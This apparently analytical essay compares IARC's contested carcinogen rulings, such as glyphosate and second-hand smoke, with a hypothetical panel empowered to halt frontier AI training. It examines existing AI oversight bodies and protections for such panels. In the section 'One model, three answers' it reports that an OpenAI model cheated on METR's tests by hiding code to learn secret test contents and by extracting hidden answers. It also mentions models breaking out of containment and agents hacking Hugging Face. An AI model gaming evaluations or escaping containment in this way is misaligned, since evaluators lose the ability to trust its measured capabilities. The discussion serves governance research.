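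Tobacco companies had fought IARC in the 1990s over a European study of second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The Independent's *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study* quotes a 1993 Philip Morris memo whose first listed aim was to "Delay the progress and/or release" of the study. Internal documents show that the industry set up a task force, used consultants to get confidential information from the investigators, and planned to influence IARC's policy and funding. When the study appeared in 1998, it estimated a 16% increase in risk, with a confidence interval that included no increase. A British newspaper had already reported this as evidence that second-hand smoke was harmless, and British American Tobacco sent the article to a paper in Bangladesh that refused cigarette advertisements. *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”* (Ong and Glantz, 2001) reports that Philip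 Morris also recruited other industries to a campaign for "sound science", which obscured its own role. WHO's expert committee report, *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000), found that the companies had hidden behind supposedly independent organisations and tried to cut WHO's budgets. The campaign confused the public but did not stop IARC, and in 2002 a Working Group put second-hand smoke in Group 1.

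### Comparing the cases

The table includes the second-hand smoke study, although it was IARC's own research and not a Monograph. "None known" means there is no prominent example, but this doesn't prove that nothing happened.

| Case | Group | Commercial stake | Litigation at the time | Rival assessment | Attacks on individuals | Government pressure | Finding withdrawn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
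| Glyphosate, 2015 | 2A | Very large, including seed | Mostly after the finding | Several bodies disagreed | Subpoenas and charges of misconduct | Threats to IARC's US funding | No |
| Four insecticides, 2015 | 2A (two), 2B (two) | Much smaller | Little | FAO/WHO meeting cleared residues of two | None known | None known | No |
| Processed and red meat, 2015 | 1 and 2A | Very large, spread over many firms | Little | Academic group advised no change in diet | Panel accused as a whole | Critical words from ministers, and from the US in 2026 | No |
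| Coffee, 2016 | 3 (was 2B) | Very large | California case over warnings | No prominent dispute | None known | None known | No |
| Aspartame, 2023 | 2B | Large | Little | WHO-linked committee kept its limit | Mostly aimed at the rival committee | Japan asked for coordination | No |
| Talc, 2024 | 2A | Mostly the cost of lawsuits | More than 60,000 claims | ECHA's committee also found a hazard | Lawsuits against researchers outside the panel | None known | No |
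| Second-hand smoke, 1998 | 1 (from 2002) | Very large | Extensive | EPA had already found a hazard | Covert approaches to investigators | Industry planned to influence IARC's funding | No |

Glyphosate was the only Monograph finding that led to this combination of subpoenas, organised campaigning and threats to IARC's budget. The closest match is the tobacco campaign, which also included hidden authorship and interference with funding. The similarity is in how companies behaved, and it doesn't mean the evidence against glyphosate is as strong as the evidence against tobacco.

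Large sales alone don't seem to make an industry fight a classification for long. Meat is a far bigger business than weedkiller, yet its producers complained loudly for a few weeks and then mostly stopped. Companies attacked individual scientists when sick people could sue a particular manufacturer, as with glyphosate and talc. Lawsuits give a company a reason to discredit experts and the legal power to demand their emails. Smokers' lawsuits probably gave tobacco companies more to lose too, though in this case they mainly feared restrictions on smoking.

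Weak evidence is a poor explanation for which classifications get attacked. IARC put diazinon in the same group as glyphosate on weaker animal evidence, yet few people outside the field have heard of it.

A rival assessment appeared in most of the cases, so its existence is a poor predictor of how bad the fight will be. Its conclusion may matter more. The rival assessment of aspartame gave companies a reassuring number to quote, while ECHA's opinion on talc deprived companies of an argument.

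Companies can also try to influence the rival panel. WHO's tobacco inquiry found that Gaston Vettorazzi, a former WHO official, took part in the FAO/WHO pesticide meeting's 1993 review of a group of fungicides while a tobacco research body was secretly paying him. The meeting reached a conclusion that suited the tobacco industry. Its officials denied that he had influenced them, and the inquiry could not settle the question because nobody had kept minutes. WHO has since required advisers to declare conflicts of interest, and the episode is not evidence about the meeting's 2016 verdict on glyphosate. But it shows why IARC's critics can't assume a second panel is more independent than the first.

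IARC withdrew none of these findings under pressure, which is the most consistent result in the table. But the table covers only ten of the 1,060 agents IARC has classified, plus second-hand smoke, and most of them are there because they made headlines. Famous cases can show what a dispute looks like but not how often a classification leads to one, and they probably make IARC's work look much more contested than it is.

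Two of the agents that IARC put in Group 1 in 2025, hepatitis D virus and Merkel cell polyomavirus, have no manufacturer to defend them. A fairer test would cover every agent classified over several years and record each one's sales and related lawsuits before counting the objections.

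## How would a finding that halts AI training resemble an IARC classification?

A halt finding is an expert ruling that an AI system has reached a capability threshold at which its developer must stop training. Training is the stage at which a company builds a model's abilities by running huge amounts of data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. Governments or companies first agree on the threshold, such as the ability to do AI research without human help. A panel then examines a particular system and decides whether it has reached that threshold. If it has, the developer must stop, and no one may reconsider whether stopping is worth the money.

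Companies have written thresholds, outside evaluators test models, and regulators can take products off the market, but nobody has yet combined these. Without a duty to stop training, the panel's ruling would only be a warning, like an IARC classification.

### Who can rule on an AI model today

At the start of December 2026, no international body could order a developer to stop training. The nearest proposal came on 22 September, when 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting of states. On the same day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme"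 to control AI.

Canada also wants a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. It would follow the example of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that AI minister Evan Solomon called the matter urgent on 3 December but did not directly say whether the board would go ahead.

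The United States and China have their own dialogue, whose aims include sharing good practice in testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump met President Xi in November, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Their written statements did not include this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

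The European Union has the most developed arrangement. Its AI Act created a scientific panel, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), and the European Commission appointed 60 experts to it in June 2026. They can send a "qualified alert" to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models. To do so, they need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the law's category of models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall into that category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations, a threshold that is much easier to check than a capability.

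A simple majority of the panel must vote for an alert. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) then gives the AI Office two weeks to act on the alert or close it, starting once the office has all the information it has asked for. If the office acts, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets the Commission ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission might try to count a pause in training as reducing risk, but the listed measures don't mention training. A company that withdrew a model from Europe could still train its successor.

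The panel is also new. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By the panel's second regular meeting on 23 November, members had helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment, and were still deciding the scope of their first projects. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no alert.

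The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider membership but less power. The General Assembly approved its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The panel reviews existing research in an annual report on non-military AI. The United Nations says the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

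The International AI Safety Report has a similar role. Britain commissioned it after a summit in 2023, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, and chose the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the report's advisers, who gave "technical feedback only". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not endorse any policy.

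Most rulings on whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore come from the companies that build the models. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its own safety framework. OpenAI had written the threshold and also decided what should follow. Two days later it began giving selected customers access, according to AFP.

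Outside evaluators check some of this work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

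### How the two kinds of finding compare

People who design AI panels usually have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an expert commission modelled on the IPCC and on similar bodies for biodiversity and the ozone layer, and the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that the UN's AI panel is often compared to the IPCC. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warns that the IPCC's consensus process has let governments put pressure on it, and that an AI equivalent would face similar pressure from developers and states.

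None of these works discusses IARC as a model, so the comparison here is an inference from the two sets of rules and the history of glyphosate. In one respect, IARC is a better match for a halt finding than the IPCC is. An IARC panel examines one agent and assigns it to a category, and the agent's manufacturer can start losing money the next day, whereas the IPCC surveys a whole field.

Both findings are also about hazard. A halt panel would ask whether a system can do something dangerous, not how likely anyone is to let it. Developers could therefore adapt the argument about dose and say that safeguards make a capability harmless in practice. OpenAI in effect took this position when it accepted that Astra had reached the Critical level and released it with restrictions. A rule requiring a halt at the threshold would exclude this argument in advance.

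The table lists the main differences. The last column describes a body that doesn't exist.

| | IARC classification | Halt finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding force | None of its own | The developer must stop |
| Evidence | Published studies and other public data | Mostly in the developer's hands |
| Experts without ties | Many, in universities and public agencies | Probably fewer with recent hands-on experience |
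| Speed | About a year from announcement to meeting | Useful only if it comes within weeks |
| Firms affected | From none to thousands | A handful |
| If the experts are wrong | A later panel can reclassify | A halt can end, but a missed danger may be permanent |

IARC's classifications have sometimes had automatic consequences, but only because others, such as California, wrote rules that refer to them. ECHA is closer to a panel that could halt AI training, because putting a pesticide in its top categories nearly bans it. In both cases a company could fight the consequence separately from the science, as Monsanto did with California's warning. A halt rule would make the consequence part of the finding, so a developer that wanted to keep training would have to overturn the finding or the agreement behind it.

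IARC develops and refines the criteria its panels apply, whereas governments would probably insist on writing the threshold for halting AI training themselves. The panel would then have to interpret wording that diplomats had negotiated.

IARC's rule that panels may use only public data worked tolerably well for glyphosate because university researchers could buy it and study the farmers who sprayed it. Nobody outside the company can buy a model that is still in training. For its evaluation, METR needed OpenAI to supply the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and told it about incidents inside the company. A strict public-data rule would have excluded much of this evidence, and would often leave a panel deciding whether to halt training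 with almost nothing to read.

The EU's rules allow private evidence but tightly restrict access to it. At least a third of the panel must authorise a request for it, and the AI Office can refuse the request to protect trade secrets. If the Commission obtains the material, only the member in charge of the task and two colleagues may see it. On a full panel of 60, as many as 57 people could vote on an alert without having read the evidence for it. IARC avoids that problem because every member of a Working Group and the company can read every study.

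The European Commission is looking for better access, and its *Call for participants* asks for expert advice on "embedded evaluations", which presumably means placing evaluators inside a company. According to an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU's most demanding duties currently rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

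The evidence would differ too. IARC gives the most weight to studies of people who already have cancer. A halt panel would have to rule before the worst harm had happened, so it would depend on tests in artificial conditions, which are more like experiments on rats. It would also have some real incidents to consider, such as when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. But the panel would need to judge what a model still in training could do, and an incident only shows what a finished model did under particular conditions.

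**Experts.** The EU bars panel members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year terms. It still filled all 60 seats, and the UN had more than 2,600 applications for its 40 places. Enough qualified people evidently want to serve, but these numbers don't show how many have tested the most advanced models. Most people who have are probably at the companies or in groups that work with them. Read strictly, the EU's rule on contracts might even exclude METR's evaluators, because they have a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. IARC would probably make such people invited specialists.

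An expert can be independent of the big developers and still have interests in AI. Bengio is co-president of LawZero alongside his UN role, and Canada is investing $150 million in his efforts to build safer AI, according to Karadeglija. Those interests are public, and they don't make his judgement wrong. A panel that excluded everyone with a stake in how AI develops would also struggle to find members who understood it.

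**Speed.** IARC's evaluation of atrazine took thirteen months to reach the panel meeting. Glyphosate had been on sale for 41 years when its panel met, so another year made little difference. But on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI, the median AI model to take the lead has held it for about seven weeks. A panel on IARC's timetable would probably rule on a model that several others had already overtaken.

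The UN panel isn't designed to work quickly either. It released a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment, but its first comprehensive report isn't due until 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The AI Office's two-week limit on alerts would be fast enough, but the regulation sets no deadline for the experts to gather evidence and agree on an alert.

A halt finding would name one company's model, which makes it more like the finding on glyphosate than the one on processed meat. Monitoring a handful of developers is easier than monitoring a whole industry, but each developer would have an enormous amount at stake. If the rule stopped only the developer that crossed the threshold, and not those close behind it, a rival could probably take the lead within weeks, and governments might hesitate to enforce the rule if that rival were foreign.

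A mistaken IARC classification can take decades to correct. Coffee stayed in Group 2B for 25 years, though people kept drinking it throughout. A mistake can still do lasting damage, since Bayer would not get its settlement money back if a new panel cleared glyphosate. A wrongly halted AI developer would keep its model and could resume training, but it would have lost time, customers and perhaps staff. Wrongly clearing a system that could copy itself or help someone build a weapon could be worse, because a later ruling might not bring it back under control.

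This is an argument for stopping when the evidence is uncertain, but it assumes that the feared harm is real and that the threshold picks out the systems that could cause it. A panel that halted training on weak evidence several times would also make governments less willing to keep the agreement, and that willingness would be hard to restore.

### One model, three answers

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system has crossed a threshold. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure does not measure how long the model can keep working.

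GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In some cases it hid code in its trial answers to find out what the secret tests contained. In another case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it counted these attempts.

Suppose an international agreement required a halt at a time horizon of 48 hours, or six eight-hour working days. This trigger is hypothetical, but the estimates in the table are METR's.

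| Cheating counts as | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Ruling based on the estimate | Ruling if the whole interval must be above 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | Continue | Continue |
| Nothing, so METR discards the attempt | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Halt | Continue |
| Success | Over 270 hours (none given) | Halt | Cannot tell |

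Under METR's standard rule, the model is clearly below the trigger, because even the top of the interval is only 40 hours, but it is far above the trigger if cheating counts as success. Panel members could therefore agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether to stop the company.

A panel could reasonably choose any of these ways of scoring. If it wants to know whether models can complete long projects honestly, it should count a stolen answer as a failure, because the model has not done the task. But finding a hole in the test environment is a skill, so a panel worried about hacking might count it as a success. Discarding the attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year of non-stop work.

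The standard rule also lowers a capable model's score each time it cheats on a task it could have completed honestly. If two models were equally able, the one that cheated more would therefore be less likely to trigger a halt. METR adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions. A panel would have to standardise those too.

For glyphosate, the choice of statistical test decided whether the lung tumours in mice counted as significant. METR's estimate likewise depends on the scoring rule, which changes it more than twentyfold.

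Whether training halts also depends on who bears the burden of proof. In the last column of the table, a halt requires the whole interval to be above 48 hours, so training continues under the middle estimate, which is very uncertain. If the developer instead had to show that the whole interval was below 48 hours, the same estimate would require a halt. If an agreement set a number of hours but not a scoring rule or a burden of proof, it would leave the most important decisions to the panel.

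METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It had warned the month before that its tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so a real 48-hour trigger would need longer and harder tests. To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical level for self-improvement, METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

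## What does the record predict for such a finding, and what could protect it?

Suppose that within the next few years a panel rules that a model in training at a leading American company has crossed an agreed threshold, and the company must stop training it. Most IARC classifications probably cause no fight, but this ruling would threaten one identifiable company with enormous losses, as the glyphosate finding did. The glyphosate case is therefore a better guide than the average Monograph. The percentages in the table are rough judgements based on a few cases.

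| Prediction | Evidence from IARC | Confidence | What would show it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer prepares its opposition before the ruling | Monsanto wrote its plan in February 2015, and the panel met in March | 90% | The developer accepts the ruling without a campaign, or its records come out and contain no plan |
| Someone issues a rival assessment that relies on private data | EFSA cited unpublished company studies that IARC's panel lacked | 85% | Six months pass without one, or its authors publish all their data |
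| Critics attack the members' interests | Portier's contract with plaintiffs' lawyers became a main argument against the finding | 90% | Critics keep to the tests and the scoring |
| The developer's home government puts pressure on the panel's money or host | Members of Congress threatened IARC's American funding | 65% | That government pays in full and leaves the panel alone for two years |
| Courts or governments narrow the effect of the halt but leave the finding in place | Judges stopped the cancer warnings, while glyphosate stayed in Group 2A | 55% | The halt takes full effect, or a court or new panel overturns the finding itself |

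A developer would probably prepare early because it would see the ruling coming. Monsanto had to guess what IARC would find, and it expected a weaker classification than IARC gave. An AI company runs most of the tests on its own model and would usually know the results before the panel did. This prediction will be hard to check because a developer's plan might never become public. Monsanto's did only because plaintiffs' lawyers obtained it.

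The opposition would probably be less united than it was over glyphosate. IARC's finding covered every manufacturer's glyphosate, but a ruling against one AI model would give its developer's rivals a chance to get ahead. Some of them might defend the panel, though they might stop once it examined their own models.

A rival assessment would probably exist before the panel ruled, because developers already judge their models against their own thresholds. Whether a government body would back the developer's assessment matters more. Monsanto's best argument was that regulators disagreed with IARC, and Johnson & Johnson had no such argument over talc. The chance of an official rival assessment is perhaps one in two.

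Critics have started accusing evaluators of conflicts of interest before any such panel exists. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed a law that would require outside testing of advanced AI. The next day HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claimed that the outside auditors would be his associates, funded by Anthropic or even connected to it by marriage. HotAir is a partisan site, and a connection doesn't show that an evaluator has misjudged a model. But few people have tested the most advanced models, so critics of any panel will find some real connections. Panel members are less certain to face subpoenas. Monsanto's subpoenas came out of lawsuits by people with cancer, and a halt might produce no lawsuit except the developer's own.

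The pressure on IARC's funding took more than a year to build. According to IARC's briefing of November 2016, Robert Aderholt, who chaired a House subcommittee on agricultural spending, wrote to the director of NIH that June to question its support for IARC. Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House oversight committee, followed in September. He wrote that IARC had "a record of controversy, retractions, and inconsistencies" and asked why NIH, with its $33 billion budget, continued to fund it. A halt to AI training would cost developers money from the first day, so letters like these would probably come sooner. This prediction is less certain because a government that had signed the halt rule might defend it, and because nobody has shown that glyphosate explains the unpaid American dues of 2025.

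Legal narrowing is the least certain of the five. Monsanto could ignore the classification once it had removed the warnings, but a developer can't separate a halt from the finding so easily. The developer could still argue over what counts as training, such as whether the rule covers adjustments to a finished model or a smaller run abroad. A friendly government could help. *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), from the campaign group NRDC, accuses the administration of supporting immunity from liability for Roundup's makers, and the administration did take Bayer's side in the Supreme Court.

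### Glyphosate stayed on sale

All five predictions draw on fights over findings that were not binding. Farmers could keep buying glyphosate, and Bayer lost billions to people who sued it. IARC has never had to defend a panel whose decision stopped a business.

This limit matters most for the encouraging part of the record, IARC's refusal to withdraw any of its contested findings under pressure. Its procedures may have been strong enough to resist, or Monsanto may not have needed to overturn the classification because it could persuade regulators and judges instead. Both explanations fit the events, but they lead to opposite forecasts for a halt panel, because a developer under a halt would have to get the finding itself overturned. ECHA's committee came closest to testing this, because Category 1B would have nearly banned glyphosate in Europe. The committee rejected that category, so it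 never had to defend such a finding.

If the finding were binding, much of the pressure would probably shift to the period before the ruling, when governments and companies settle the wording of the trigger, choose the members and set the timetable.

The wording is already under discussion. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's proposal, suggested shared capability thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so a lower figure is better. A panel using it would avoid METR's problem of how to count cheating, since the model has no task to cheat on. But the figure depends on which text the testers choose, and it doesn't show whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone build a weapon.

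OpenAI also proposed that a developer should have to show "sufficient safeguards" before crossing a threshold. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, so doubtful evidence would favour stopping. But whoever decides what "sufficient" means would control the outcome, and OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.

Small changes in wording could also remove most of a rule's effect. Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" can help improve later ones. A company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that none of them was significant. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the proposal's effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement, and he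 called that assumption generous.

Appointments to a halt panel would matter more than they do at IARC, which recruits a new panel for each volume. A halt panel would have to act within weeks, so it would probably need standing members, and a company or government could spend years trying to influence who was selected. The pesticide industry's clearest success in changing a panel's membership came at EPA, which dropped Peter Infante from its glyphosate panel after CropLife America objected to him. In September 2026 President Trump said he was considering a 10-member committee on AI safety, but he didn't name candidates or explain how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. If such a committee gained the power to halt training, the choice of its first members could affect its decisions more than its rules would.

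Timing barely affected the glyphosate dispute, but AI companies compete over much shorter periods. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer could gain a lot by supplying evidence slowly or asking for one more test, and its rivals would have reason to demand a quick ruling. An agreement could remove some of the incentive to delay by requiring training to stop while the panel waits for evidence.

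A panel could also be better informed if its findings were binding. Manufacturers give their studies to pesticide regulators because they can't sell the product without approval. IARC doesn't approve products, so it lacks that leverage. A panel that could stop AI training could demand access as a condition of letting the training proceed.

### How companies and governments behaved in 2026

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that a halt would meet strong resistance. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

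On 29 September President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Nobody can enforce these commitments in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the president's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

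Other evidence suggests developers will accept some delay. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Reuters reported that month that the company had also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). When a new model advances the frontier, the company now also waits 14 days before using it to improve later ones.

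A company may be able to postpone a training run without losing much of its progress. Lifland's group estimates that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If the 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the group estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These are medians from a speculative model with very wide uncertainty.

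The companies also decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when its security work is good enough. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors in October, before its stock market listing, that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. A false statement to investors would carry legal risk. The disclosure makes the delay more credible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have stopped if outsiders had told it to.

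Amodei's proposed law is better evidence on that point. He wants the government to be able to block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. Monsanto never asked for a body that could stop its sales. Amodei also argues, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. Monsanto won in the Supreme Court by arguing nearly the opposite, that it had used the label the government approved.

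But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, which leaves the judgement with Anthropic. A company can sincerely support a law that binds all its competitors and still fight the first ruling against its own model. Competitive pressure also remains. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

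The leading American developers now seem less likely than Monsanto was to oppose the existence of a panel. It is much less clear how one of them would respond to a halt, because every stop so far has been voluntary. The government's position could also change. Lotz reported at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new AI restrictions were growing.

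### Shielding a panel that can be wrong

People can draw two lessons from IARC that seem to conflict. The first is that expert bodies need protection from subpoenas and funding threats like those that followed the glyphosate finding. If candidates for a halt panel expected the same treatment, some good ones would refuse to serve, and those who served might hesitate to rule against a powerful company.

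The other lesson is that a hazard panel can make mistakes and should not have the power to stop a business. The glyphosate panel never saw unpublished results that would have brought its estimate closer to no effect. Coffee stayed in Group 2B for 25 years. IARC's panels also have no duty to consider what their findings cost, which is acceptable only because someone else decides how to act on them.

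Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar objection to Amodei's proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker, he complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Lifland agrees that contested judgements look unavoidable, because nobody can measure these risks well. He still prefers giving the power to government, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest.

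Both lessons are sound. Shielding experts from pressure makes the second more important, because it can also keep their mistakes from being corrected. IARC kept its drafts private to protect its members, and then it couldn't prove why they had edited the chapter on animal studies.

Making each halt temporary could limit the harm. A ruling could stop training for 60 days and then lapse unless a second panel, with different members, confirmed it on the original evidence and anything new. The developer couldn't get out of the first stop by lobbying, and a mistaken first ruling would hold it up for two months rather than 25 years. This would not help if a panel wrongly cleared a dangerous system. To reduce that risk, the panel would need the power to reopen a case when new evidence appeared.

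### How the protections fared at IARC

IARC benefited from publishing its rules in advance. The Preamble that governed the 2015 meeting was nine years old, so nobody could plausibly claim that the agency had written it to target glyphosate. Critics had to argue about how the panel graded the evidence, and they found plenty to dispute because the rules left so much to judgement. A halt agreement would need tighter rules, and it should fix the scoring method and the burden of proof before anyone knows which model will be assessed first. Companies would then fight hard over the drafting, but at that stage every developer would have to consider how the rules might affect its rivals as well as itself.

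Admitting observers took little effort and helped IARC. Monsanto and the European Crop Protection Association each had one at the glyphosate meeting, and the favourable report by Monsanto's observer later helped IARC defend itself. The report didn't stop Monsanto from accusing IARC of hiding the truth, so observers are more useful for persuading later readers than for deterring a determined opponent. A halt panel could admit the developer under examination but not its competitors, who might learn trade secrets. Observers from several governments would be safer.

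Equal shares of funding partly protected IARC by keeping the American dues small enough for the agency to survive without them. Research grants had no such protection. According to IARC's minutes, a working group on the agency's finances concluded in 2026 that it should rely less on short-term money with conditions attached. When the group proposed a separate reserve for dues that might never arrive, Germany warned that the change must not weaken the principle that members pay in full and on time.

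A halt panel should cost little compared with the industry it supervises, so its funders could pay for several years in advance. That would weaken threats to cut its budget, but it wouldn't stop the host country from refusing visas to panel members or withholding the computing power needed for tests.

IARC's conflict rules worked until the meeting, and *The Lancet Oncology* made its own check before it printed the summary. The rules failed afterwards, when Portier was free to sign with the law firms. The 2019 rule that Working Group members should wait for the full volume closes only part of this gap.

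Members of a halt panel should wait longer, perhaps two years, before they work for a developer, an investor in one, or anyone suing or campaigning against one. The rule should also cover advisers who don't vote. It would put off some candidates, so the panel might have to pay well. It also wouldn't silence critics like HotAir, who object to evaluators' past funding and personal connections.

IARC's restriction to public data fared worst as a way of getting the science right, although it kept the panel's reasoning open to inspection. A panel whose findings would halt AI training can't use that restriction. Companies have begun to let outside evaluators in, and Anthropic agreed in October to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. But thezvi writes that this falls short of the "employee-like" access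 the companies promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worries that a company could game a required risk report by meeting only the letter of the law.

A panel with binding powers should require the developer to show the evidence it relies on to every voting member, each of whom would be bound to secrecy. The panel could publish that evidence once its commercial value had faded, which in this industry might take only a year or two. Outsiders could eventually check the ruling, though too late to help a company that had stopped training for a bad reason.

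Members had weak legal protection, since Monsanto's lawyers sent subpoenas despite the United Nations immunities that IARC and WHO claimed. The treaty or law that creates a halt panel should cover members' legal fees and any damages for honest mistakes, and require anyone seeking documents to go to the panel instead of to individuals or their universities.

Complete immunity would go too far. Sworn testimony in the lawsuits established when Portier signed his contract and what Blair knew about the unpublished cohort, and the same lawsuits exposed Monsanto's ghostwriting. A judge or inspector with access to the panel's full records could look for such problems without giving a company years of email from a scientist who had ruled against it.
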